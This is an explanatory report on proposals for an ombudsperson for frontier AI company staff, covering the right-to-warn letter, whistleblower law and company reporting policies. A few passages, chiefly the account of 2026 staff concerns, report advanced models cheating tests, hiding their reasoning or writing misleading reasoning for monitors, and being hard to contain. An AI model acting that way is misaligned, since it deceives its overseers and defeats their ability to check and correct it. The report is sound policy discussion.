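# Proposals for an independent ombudsperson for frontier AI employees

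## What an ombudsperson is and why AI company staff might need one

An ombudsperson is a person or office outside an organisation's chain of command that receives concerns in confidence and helps resolve them. The word comes from the Swedish "ombudsman", meaning "representative", and people in the profession now mostly shorten it to "ombuds". Governments, universities, hospitals and companies have such offices. Frontier AI companies are the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Proposals to create an ombudsperson for their employees go back to a 2024 open letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn" about the technology.

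The argument for such an office starts with the people who train and test a new model, because they learn what it can do before anyone outside the company. Much of what might worry them breaks no law. The proposals use the term "risk-related concern" for an argument that an AI system is causing or could cause harm, whether or not anyone has done something illegal.

### What the office does

The kind of ombudsperson most companies appoint is called an "organizational ombuds". Howard (2022), in *What Is an Organizational Ombuds*, traces the American version to the early 1960s and lists its four principles: independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. When an employee brings a concern, the ombudsperson listens, explains the relevant policies, and helps the employee work out the options before choosing one. The ombudsperson may coach the employee on how to put the case to a manager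 or, with permission, bring the two sides together. The ombudsperson also reports patterns across many visits to senior leaders, without naming anyone. According to a specialist blogger cited by Rowe and MacAllister (2025), organisations together appoint at least one new ombuds a week.

The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026), a model law that the association wants every US state to adopt, bars an organizational ombuds from conducting formal investigations, making policy or keeping permanent records of confidential conversations. The ombuds reports to the highest suitable level of the organization, manages a separate budget, and can refuse to reveal what visitors said, even in court. An exception applies where the ombuds sees an imminent risk of serious harm. This exception suits threats of violence better than concerns about AI, because the harm a researcher fears from next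 year's model may be serious but is hardly imminent.

An ombuds office resembles several other offices, including hotlines, which are a way to deliver a report. OpenAI opened a round-the-clock hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. Employees can use it to raise concerns anonymously, according to the company's page on its *Raising Concerns Policy*. The Human Resource Institute's *Ethics, HR and the Importance of Ombuds Programs* (2005) classes hotlines and compliance policies as formal channels and an ombuds office as an informal one. The difference matters most to someone who has not yet decided whether to report anything.

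MWI, a dispute-resolution firm, points out that compliance, legal and ethics staff act as the organisation's agents, so what they hear can oblige them to open an investigation. An employee who tells a compliance officer about a problem therefore loses control over what happens next, while a conversation with an ombudsperson stays off the record.

Unlike a regulator, an ombudsperson cannot give orders. The American Bar Association's *Standards for the Establishment and Operation of Ombuds Offices* (2004) rule out binding decisions and any power to compel an organisation to follow a recommendation. The office has to rely on persuasion and on its access to the organisation's senior leaders.

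An ombudsperson is also not anyone's lawyer. Under the same standards, telling the ombuds about wrongdoing may not count as notifying the company, and the timing of formal action can affect a person's legal rights. An employee could have months of helpful conversations and still have no record to support a later claim of retaliation (dismissal, lost pay or other harm for raising a concern).

Some ombuds offices are neutral, while others advocate for the people who come to them. The ABA Journal notes that some advocate for nursing home patients, for example. USOA, an American association of ombudsmen, considers such advocacy contrary to the whole idea of the job. The AI proposals combine the two models. They call for an office that everyone can trust as impartial and that will also press the company to act.

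### Why whistleblower law fits AI poorly

Employees who report wrongdoing already have some legal protection, and in other industries they are an important source of information. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites an estimate that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. But much of what AI staff worry about, unlike fraud, is not a crime, and this is the largest gap in the law.

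No single US statute protects all whistleblowers. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if they don't name a broken law. Private-sector workers mostly lack this protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law protects these workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of legal violations. New York is the exception they name. California's main whistleblower statute, which matters most to frontier AI staff, protects only reports of legal violations.

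Bullock and Arnold (2025) give this example in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company trains a model that outperforms its rivals' models. A routine safety test finds that, after some effort to get round its safeguards, the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to defeat, publicly misstates the test results and releases the model. It then fires an employee who confidentially reported the real results to a government agency. It is very uncertain whether the company's conduct is illegal before a disaster happens, though a creative prosecutor might find a crime in it afterwards, and it is also very uncertain whether the employee is legally protected.

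California has since narrowed the gap with a law on frontier AI known as SB 53. It protects reports that a company has broken the act itself, as well as reports of catastrophic danger. According to Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared the statute with a federal bill, a catastrophic danger is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, through one of a short list of routes such as help with a biological weapon or escape from the developer's control. Damage of tens of millions of dollars falls far below that threshold, so the employee in the example would have to show that the attacks could reach it, or that the company's public statements had breached some other part of the act. Gantt gives the example of a model that draws users into emotional dependence and contributes to psychotic episodes,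 which endangers health but is probably outside the statute.

The federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Congress had not passed it when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, expect it not to cover fears of highly speculative future harms or disclosures to the press. The bill would protect reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to this phrase because an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee had no protection.

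Pay adds to the pressure. Frontier AI companies pay staff heavily in equity, meaning shares or similar claims that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures for Anthropic engineers that put median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. An employee who loses their job may also lose equity worth several years' salary. In 2024, OpenAI tied researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's equity, worth nearly $2 million, to a promise never to criticise the company. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Courts have not settled whether an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover unvested shares, and some have treated their value as speculative. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should make that value easier for its staff to prove, but it does not settle whether they are owed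 the shares.

Many staff also depend on their employer for the right to live in the United States. Gitau and colleagues name the H-1B, O-1 and L-1 visas, all of which require continued sponsorship. Dismissal can uproot a family and undo years of progress towards permanent residence long before a court decides whether the dismissal was lawful. The federal bill's ban on retaliation does not mention immigration status.

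Safety researchers face a further problem, which lawyers discuss under the name "duty speech". Their job is to look for dangers and report them, and state laws differ on whether a report made as part of someone's job counts as whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer could argue that the researcher was merely doing the job. SB 53, by contrast, covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher on the safety team probably qualifies, but an engineer who happens to find the same problem while training the model may not. Outside testers are worse off, because under the federal bill as drafted, someone who works for an independent evaluation organisation is not the AI company's employee or contractor and so has no clear protection against the company.

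Much of this legal analysis comes from people who campaign for stronger statutes; Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports company insiders. They argue that legislation can close the gaps, and a sentence or two of drafting would probably close several of them. But anti-retaliation law compensates employees only after they have been harmed, and only if they can prove the cause. An ombudsperson could help earlier, while the employer may not know who raised the concern, and employees could bring concerns that fit no legal category. An ombudsperson could not restore a lost visa or lost shares, and might not be able to conceal who spoke in a team of six people.

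### Staff concerns in 2026

Mills (2026) reported in the November Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that are far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Part of the problem is a training method that rewards models for passing tests, which also makes them better at cheating. Researchers have also seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

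Several employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and staff with direct knowledge of the models feared that companies would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even if that hurts the company.

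The sources are unnamed, so readers cannot tell how close each was to the tests. Their decision to go to a journalist is still significant, because little of what they described is plainly illegal and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to journalists.

Others have spoken under their own names. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two researchers still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with parts of the criticism, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our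 lives”* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align such systems. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development.

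Staff have spoken out publicly, but in general judgements about the direction of the industry. Confidentiality agreements make it much riskier to publish a particular test result from an unreleased model. An employee worried about such a result needs someone who is allowed to see the evidence and can get an answer from the company. Fear of reprisal is also hard to dispel. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and gave another reason, which she denies. Retaliation would be very hard to prove in such a case, and colleagues deciding whether to speak up can see that.

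Most people will try their own employer first. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites US Securities and Exchange Commission data on people the agency paid for tips about financial misconduct. Three-quarters of them had first tried to deal with the matter inside their organisation. The figure leaves out everyone whose employer fixed the problem, so it can't show how often internal channels fail.

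### Three possible hosts and five questions

Much depends on which body hosts the office, since the host houses it, pays for it and appoints the person who runs it. The three main candidates are an AI company, an industry-wide body and a government agency. A company's own ombudsperson would serve its staff and be close to the models and the people who make decisions about them. An industry-wide ombudsperson could serve the employees of every company but would be further from each. The government agency could be a regulator or an AI safety institute, which tests and studies advanced AI but usually has no power to regulate it.

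Five questions apply to each arrangement, and to the offices in other industries that might serve as models:

1. Who can use the office? A service for employees alone would shut out contractors, former staff and outside testers.

2. What can it do with a concern? It might only advise the person who brings one, or it might be able to take the matter to the board, open an inquiry or alert a regulator.

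3. Can it judge the concern? Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives AI disclosures to have technical experts within reach, and an ombudsperson facing a disputed test result would need them too.

4. What secrets may it see? The evidence may include trade secrets, or details that would help someone steal a model or build a weapon.

5. Who controls its money and appointments? The American Bar Association's 2004 standards offer a practical test: whether anyone whose conduct the office might examine can abolish it, remove the ombudsperson or cut the budget in retaliation.

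## What the 2024 right-to-warn letter asked for

The right-to-warn letter grew out of a dispute over the agreements OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, after two years on the company's governance and safety teams, because he no longer trusted it to build highly capable AI responsibly. He had 60 days to sign a promise of silence that OpenAI had tied to his equity, and on 11 May he disclosed in an online comment that he had refused. The equity was about 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still limited what he could say.

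Six days later the news site Vox published the terms. Its reporter, quoted in Willison (2024), described a lifelong ban on criticising the company and said that even admitting the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had earned. The secrecy helps explain how the practice lasted, since people who had signed could not warn those who were about to. More than 500 people may have signed.

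Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never used the clause and that he had not known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Within days, Gizmodo reported on leaked documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that tied equity to silence. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

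The releases varied. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, collected the wording from several recipients. Some messages released the person outright, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than giving up the right to enforce it. Jeremy Schlatter, a former employee, noticed that his message lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so he had to ask the company for permission to say that it had released him.

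Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, contacted Kokotajlo after the Vox story and represented the group without charge. On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, his fellow organiser Daniel Ziegler and eleven others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory then working at a frontier AI company, and he said he had nothing to warn about at the time. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

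The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' dangers and the weakness of their safeguards, but have little duty to tell governments and none to tell civil society. Employees could share this information, they said, but confidentiality agreements let them speak only to the companies that might be at fault. One signatory, Jacob Hilton, gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for handling severe risks from its models. He thought the framework was thorough, but said that a team given too little time for its tests could complain only to OpenAI, because breaking a voluntary commitment is not a crime.

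### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

1. To make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits.

2. To provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can take risk-related concerns to the board, to regulators and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".

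3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise these concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.

4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a signatory who had spent three years at OpenAI, matches each principle to a kind of information. The ban on gagging agreements covers opinions and facts that are already public. The anonymous process covers any confidential information (which can mean anything a company has not published) related to a concern, including trade secrets. The principle of open criticism covers confidential information other than trade secrets. For example, if a company's managers say freely in the office that they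 don't care whether its systems make fair decisions, an employee could repeat that outside, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Only the fourth principle would protect someone who made trade secrets public, and only as a last resort.

Saunders also gives examples of how a company can claim to welcome criticism while discouraging it. In one, a company invites staff to post every month about how its safety work is going, "warts and all", then quietly reprimands those who post anything negative. The public sees cheerful reports and can't tell what is missing.

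### One report, three recipients

The later proposals developed from the independent organisation in the letter's second principle, though the signatories did not use the word "ombudsperson". The organisation would receive concerns in confidence and have the expertise to judge them. The signatories did not ask for it to advise employees or negotiate with the company, which is much of what an organisational ombuds does.

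Saunders says that employees who trust the company's leaders can talk to them, so the process is for employees who have reason not to trust them. Executives have an incentive to play down a problem that could hurt the company's reputation, and a report that reaches only them may go no further. He therefore wants the board and the outside bodies to receive reports at the same time, so that someone without a conflict of interest can evaluate them. If the board heard first, it could settle on an explanation, or let the release go ahead, before any outsider knew about the concern.

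In Saunders's example of a good process, an anonymous report goes to every member of the board. It also goes to a specified type of official at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, if the subject falls within that agency's work, and to someone with a technical background at a government body that has expertise but no regulatory power. Saunders doesn't name such a body, but the description fits an AI safety institute. He includes it because there may be no regulator for the risk, or the regulator may not understand it.

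His example of a bad process is a whistleblower phone line to a single board member, who can tell who is calling and can keep the matter quiet if it would embarrass the company. The employee loses anonymity and reaches only one person, whose interests may be the same as management's. Many organisations would still regard a direct line to the board as a strong safeguard.

The independent body would have to keep what it learned confidential. Saunders accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in confidentiality. As an example of misuse by staff, he describes an employee who fills in the form with intellectual property unrelated to any concern, hoping it will leak. A body that let such material leak would soon lose the companies' cooperation, and perhaps the employees' too, since a leaked document can identify the person who sent it.

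Secrecy limits what the body can do when a company ignores it. Saunders suggests that the body could say publicly that it had recently received several confidential concerns, that it could not describe them, and that it thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. Outsiders would have to take this on trust, so the statement would be only as credible as the body itself. The company would also find it hard to respond, because it could not rebut unstated evidence without disclosing its own. The body would therefore need to make such statements rarely and accurately.

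Neither the letter nor the commentary explains how to make anonymity verifiable, meaning that the person making a report can check the design without trusting the company. Even if software hides where a message came from, its contents can narrow down who sent it, for example when only four people had seen the test result it describes.

### The bargain over going public

Under the fourth principle, staff accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should use it before going to the public. Until then, they remain free to speak publicly. A company can therefore reduce public disclosures by building a process that employees are willing to use.

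Saunders illustrates the exchange with an imaginary employee called Eve. She reports a concern through the anonymous process, and company policy allows 30 days for a reply saying how the company will deal with it. After 30 days without a reply, she talks to a journalist, revealing as little confidential information as she can. The fourth principle would bar the company from punishing her. It would not protect her if she had never tried the available process and instead posted a rant on Twitter that included intellectual property.

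Failure is easiest to recognise when the company doesn't reply at all. If it replies on day 29 that it has considered the concern and disagrees, Eve has her answer within the deadline, but any danger remains. Saunders writes that staff should never need the public option if other processes are "fair and responsive", so a prompt but dismissive reply might still count as failure, though someone would have to judge whether it was fair. His example also makes no allowance for urgency. If the company plans to release the model on day ten, waiting for the deadline would defeat the purpose of the report.

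If the company accuses Eve of bypassing the process, she has to prove that she made the earlier anonymous report. She would need some form of receipt, and producing it would end her anonymity. Deadlines matter too. In the January 2026 version of its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI promises an update on misconduct reports within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. It sets no such limit for AI safety concerns, so an employee there could not easily tell when the company had run out of time.

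The fourth principle drew the sharpest criticism. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, supported some form of whistleblower protection but thought the letter was a serious error. He argued that disclosing a frontier company's confidential information can be dangerous in itself, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to do it on their own judgement. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers reserved the right to expose what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought out her ethical views on launches, even though they knew she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

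Achiam's description is closer to the situation in June 2024 than to the arrangement the signatories wanted, in which staff must first use a working process and disclose only what is necessary. By the signatories' standard, no adequate process existed in June 2024, so each employee would have been free to decide what to publish. Mowshowitz thought Achiam exaggerated, but that the principle still went too far and that no company's promise not to retaliate would be believable. He thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist someone who sounds an alarm, even if they can't be expected to keep employing that person. Askell's reply is persuasive about arguments inside the company, but Achiam was worried about what happens when someone loses the argument and takes it outside.

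### What the letter left open

Saunders described the principles as a direction for laws and company policies, and expected whoever implemented them to work out the details. The largest gap is who would host the independent organisation. The signatories asked companies to "facilitate" the process, which could mean choosing and paying for the organisation, or merely not obstructing it. Saunders says the company should give the organisation no incentive to minimise concerns. An ordinary contract that the company could decline to renew would fail that test, but he does not say where else the money would come from. A government body would solve the funding problem but make the office depend on the government of the day. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier later proposed an independent hotline, which could also fill the role.

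The signatories also did not say whether the organisation receiving a concern could demand documents, question other staff, require an answer from the company or ask for a release to be delayed. Without any of these powers, it would often have only one employee's account to rely on. Saunders's public statement is the only means of pressure described in either text.

No one settled who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If the company decides, it can declare any hotline adequate and treat everyone who goes public as a rule-breaker. If the employee decides, much of Achiam's objection applies again. A court could decide, but only after the disclosure and probably after the dismissal, so Eve would be risking her career on a prediction of its ruling. The independent organisation seems best placed to decide, because it would have seen the original report and the company's reply.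 But it would have to judge its own performance whenever the complaint was that it had done nothing. Some critics have a deeper objection to any rule that staff must use an internal process first, because the process may absorb dissent without resolving it.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI responded the same day. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), it praised its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members and company safety leaders. The hotline and committee were both internal, so the reply did not address the request for an outside recipient. The company also said it had released all former employees from non-disparagement terms and warned that careless disclosures could help "bad actors", according to Android Authority's *AI insiders call for industry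 safety and whistleblower protection* (2024). Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Axios, and a Google spokesman declined to comment to the New York Times.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, three days before the letter appeared, and that it would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. AIWI notes that an expert report commissioned by California's governor referred to the signatories' demands. SB 53 drew on that report. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

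Of the letter's requests, the leading companies had come closest by late 2026 to meeting the first, on gagging agreements. In January the AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that such agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0. Private companies may still put quieter pressure on employees, because they control who can sell their shares. Saunders complained in 2024 that OpenAI had not said whether it would exclude critics from those sales. The company later said it did not expect to change its policy of making everyone the same offer.

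OpenAI has only part of the anonymous reporting process that the letter asked for. Its compliance team runs an anonymous hotline and passes safety concerns to the board's safety committee "as appropriate". OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify a reporter, but its policy doesn't describe any way for the reporter to check this. Staff may report to regulators or Congress without telling the company, but they must do so separately. The policy doesn't name an independent expert organisation, and it covers former employees only in an appendix for the European Union.

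It is harder to judge whether companies allow open criticism. In 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the race to build more powerful systems, and some kept their jobs. But OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, after which Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

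The companies have moved least on protection for staff who go public. OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have promised immunity for them. The closest match to the fourth principle is in European law, which OpenAI summarises in the same appendix. A worker there may be protected for speaking to the press if an earlier report brought no appropriate action within the legal time limit. The worker may also be protected without waiting if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law therefore includes the deadline and the urgent exception that Eve's case lacked, but it covers only possible breaches of EU law, and many of the risks that worried the signatories would not qualify.

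## Reporting channels inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let staff report safety concerns anonymously, but differ in how much they disclose about what happens after a report. OpenAI has published a full policy on raising concerns. Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its own safety rules. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own and relies on Google's code of conduct.

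### How OpenAI handles a concern

OpenAI's January 2026 policy separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct covers violations of law or company policy, and workplace hazards. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's models or products could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule.

A researcher at OpenAI might believe that her team had too little time to test a model before launch, the situation Jacob Hilton worried about in 2024. OpenAI would expect her to raise this first in ordinary research and launch discussions, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. If those discussions don't resolve her concern, or she is uneasy about raising it there, she can go to the Compliance team at any time, directly or through the Integrity Line. The hotline lets Compliance send her questions without learning who she is.

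Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. They assess whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If they conclude that it is a business or policy decision and that the right people took part, the matter can end there. They can also pass it to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (which advises leadership internally on severe risks), or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

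The review therefore examines how OpenAI made the decision, not whether the decision was safe. If the head of research knew about the short testing period and approved the launch anyway, Compliance could find that the process had worked, leaving the researcher's concern unresolved. OpenAI states that the review is not a formal investigation. Compliance will tell her when it has finished and will share the outcome "to the extent appropriate", but it doesn't promise to give her reasons or a completion date.

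OpenAI has a more definite process for misconduct reports. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy, then discusses the findings with HR and agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager. The reporter should normally get an update within 30 days. After complaints about issues such as retaliation or harassment, the company may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the case closes. The board's Audit Committee may be told of serious allegations.

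Either process could apply to the same facts. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of an AI safety concern, but treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. The researcher gets a review if managers shortened the tests by mistake, but should get an investigation with deadlines if they did it knowingly. She may have no way of knowing whether it was intentional, which is one of the things an investigation would establish. The policy doesn't explain how Compliance should choose between the processes when a report doesn't settle that question.

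The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had criticised OpenAI's previous policy, a three-page document from 2024, and shared 13 recommendations with the company. In its preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that the revision at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received the recommendations. AIWI called the result the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy of any frontier AI company. It welcomed the larger role for Compliance, because Legal had been heavily involved under the old policy and a company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company. It also welcomed the separate category for AI safety and the new deadlines, although these apply only to misconduct.

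AIWI found other gaps. It could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. An employee who disagrees with an outcome has no stated right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. Only the appendix for the European Union requires the reporter's consent before OpenAI shares their identity more widely. AIWI also found no commitment to measure how well the system works or to report on its use to the board, staff or public. AIWI's Karl Koch has asked companies to publish how many reports they receive and what became of them. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer published *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* in December 2025. Koch also told Transformer that an AI company he declined to name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

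AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they take a high-stakes concern to Compliance. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Most whistleblowers go to their employer first, so that figure doesn't measure how much riskier the internal route is. AIWI has a stronger argument in a US Supreme Court ruling that the anti-retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, do not protect people who report to their employer but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

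### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic describes three internal channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for incidents of harmful use, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing severe risks. The reporting policy Anthropic has published covers only the anonymous channel. A broader whistleblowing policy, which it has kept internal, covers other kinds of misconduct.

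Anthropic employees who suspect a breach can report it anonymously through NAVEX, an outside compliance service, as AIWI explained when the reporting policy first came out in December 2025. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. Research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use the channel. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the reporting policy to add more ways to report and a route for informal inquiries. Employees can now ask whether something counts as a breach before reporting it, which is part of what an ombudsperson would offer.

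Anthropic has disclosed less about what happens after an employee makes a report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) scored companies' policies on 29 points, each from 0 to 10. Anthropic got 10 for anonymous two-way communication and 10 for the expertise and independence of its investigators. It got 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, for giving feedback within three months, for a right of appeal, and for a separate route for complaints about senior executives or directors. The institute also gives 0 when it finds no information, so Anthropic may do some of these things without having said so, and an employee deciding whether to report cannot tell which ones.

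The anonymous channel covers noncompliance with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company can rewrite. The 2026 index criticised Anthropic for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development when it issued version 3.0 of the policy. Once the company drops a commitment, employees can't use this channel to report breaches of it, even if they think the old rule was right. Anthropic told the institute in 2025 that its whistleblowing policy also covers credible safety concerns about conduct that breaks no rule. That presumably refers to the internal policy, which outsiders can't check.

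Google's code of conduct lists where staff and contractors can take concerns and forbids retaliation. Everything else on record about Google DeepMind's process comes from its answers to the institute's 2025 survey. In the 2026 round, Google DeepMind reported no changes and skipped the whistleblowing questions.

### The 2025 survey of company policies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) included a survey of 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Most were multiple choice, and companies could skip any they found difficult or inconvenient. Five of the eight companies in the index took part: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions, and Anthropic left some of them blank. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025, before Anthropic published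 its policy and OpenAI revised its own.

The Future of Life Institute published these answers on who can receive a report and how soon the company must respond:

| Company | Recipients | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Board member or committee; compliance or risk officer; legal; HR; independent third party; government authority | None |
| xAI | Manager; legal; HR; government authority | None |
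| Anthropic | No answer | No answer |
| Google DeepMind | The same as OpenAI, plus a dedicated ethics or whistleblowing officer | Acknowledgement in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90; the reporter may go higher, or to outside parties such as regulators, if the company misses them |

No recorded answer in 2025 or 2026 included "Ombudsperson", which was one of the options for recipients. This doesn't quite prove that none of the companies has one, because an organisational ombuds does not take formal reports, so a company could have one and still not select that option. But OpenAI's list of places to take a concern doesn't include one either.

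The Future of Life Institute's (2025) scorecard uses "ombudsperson" in another sense, defining an "Ombudsperson Channel" as a reporting channel operated by an outside whistleblowing service. OpenAI and Meta scored 10 for this in 2025, and Anthropic did in 2026. These scores mean that the three companies use an outside supplier for their hotlines, not that they have an ombudsperson. The "independent third party" that OpenAI ticked as a recipient may be the same kind of supplier, since its policy names no outside body other than government authorities.

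All four companies that answered the question on independence chose the strongest of three statements, reporting that their whistleblowing staff can hire outside experts and open investigations without management's approval, even into senior managers. The question did not cover who appoints those staff, sets their budget or can overrule their findings. The institute also scored whether a company has an impartial person or department to receive reports, ideally one attached to the board. OpenAI's score on this measure fell from 6 in 2025 to 3 in 2026, although AIWI thought the revision had helped by strengthening Compliance.

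Some of the companies' survey answers don't match the other evidence. OpenAI listed the board as a recipient in both years, but its 2026 policy gives employees no way to write to the board directly. OpenAI also reported in 2026 that it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives updates within 30. The institute gave it full marks for both, although its policy sets those deadlines only for misconduct reports. Google DeepMind claimed the most generous deadlines, yet the institute gave Google 0 for prompt acknowledgement and 2 for timely feedback. At least one score also appears to be wrong, since OpenAI received 0 in 2026 for anonymous two-way communication, which its policy offers. The survey is the best comparison available, but it records what companies chose to say about themselves, and a difference of a few points means little.

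Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in 2025 that their policies explicitly cover misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public. OpenAI did not tick the option for such statements in its 2025 or 2026 answers. If OpenAI misstated its test results, as a company does in Bullock and Arnold's example, an employee would have to report the false statement as a legal violation or argue that it made the model more dangerous.

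### The internal channel that California requires

SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and also requires large developers to run an internal reporting channel. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, covered employees must be able to use the channel anonymously to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The company must then update the employee every month on the investigation and any action it has taken. Illinois's SB 315 has a matching provision.

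The California law also requires companies to report this activity to their officers and directors every quarter, according to AIWI, with a separate route for allegations against senior leaders. Companies must tell employees every year about their rights under the law. AIWI found only one of these commitments in OpenAI's policy, the single update within 30 days, but noted that the company may meet the others in practice.

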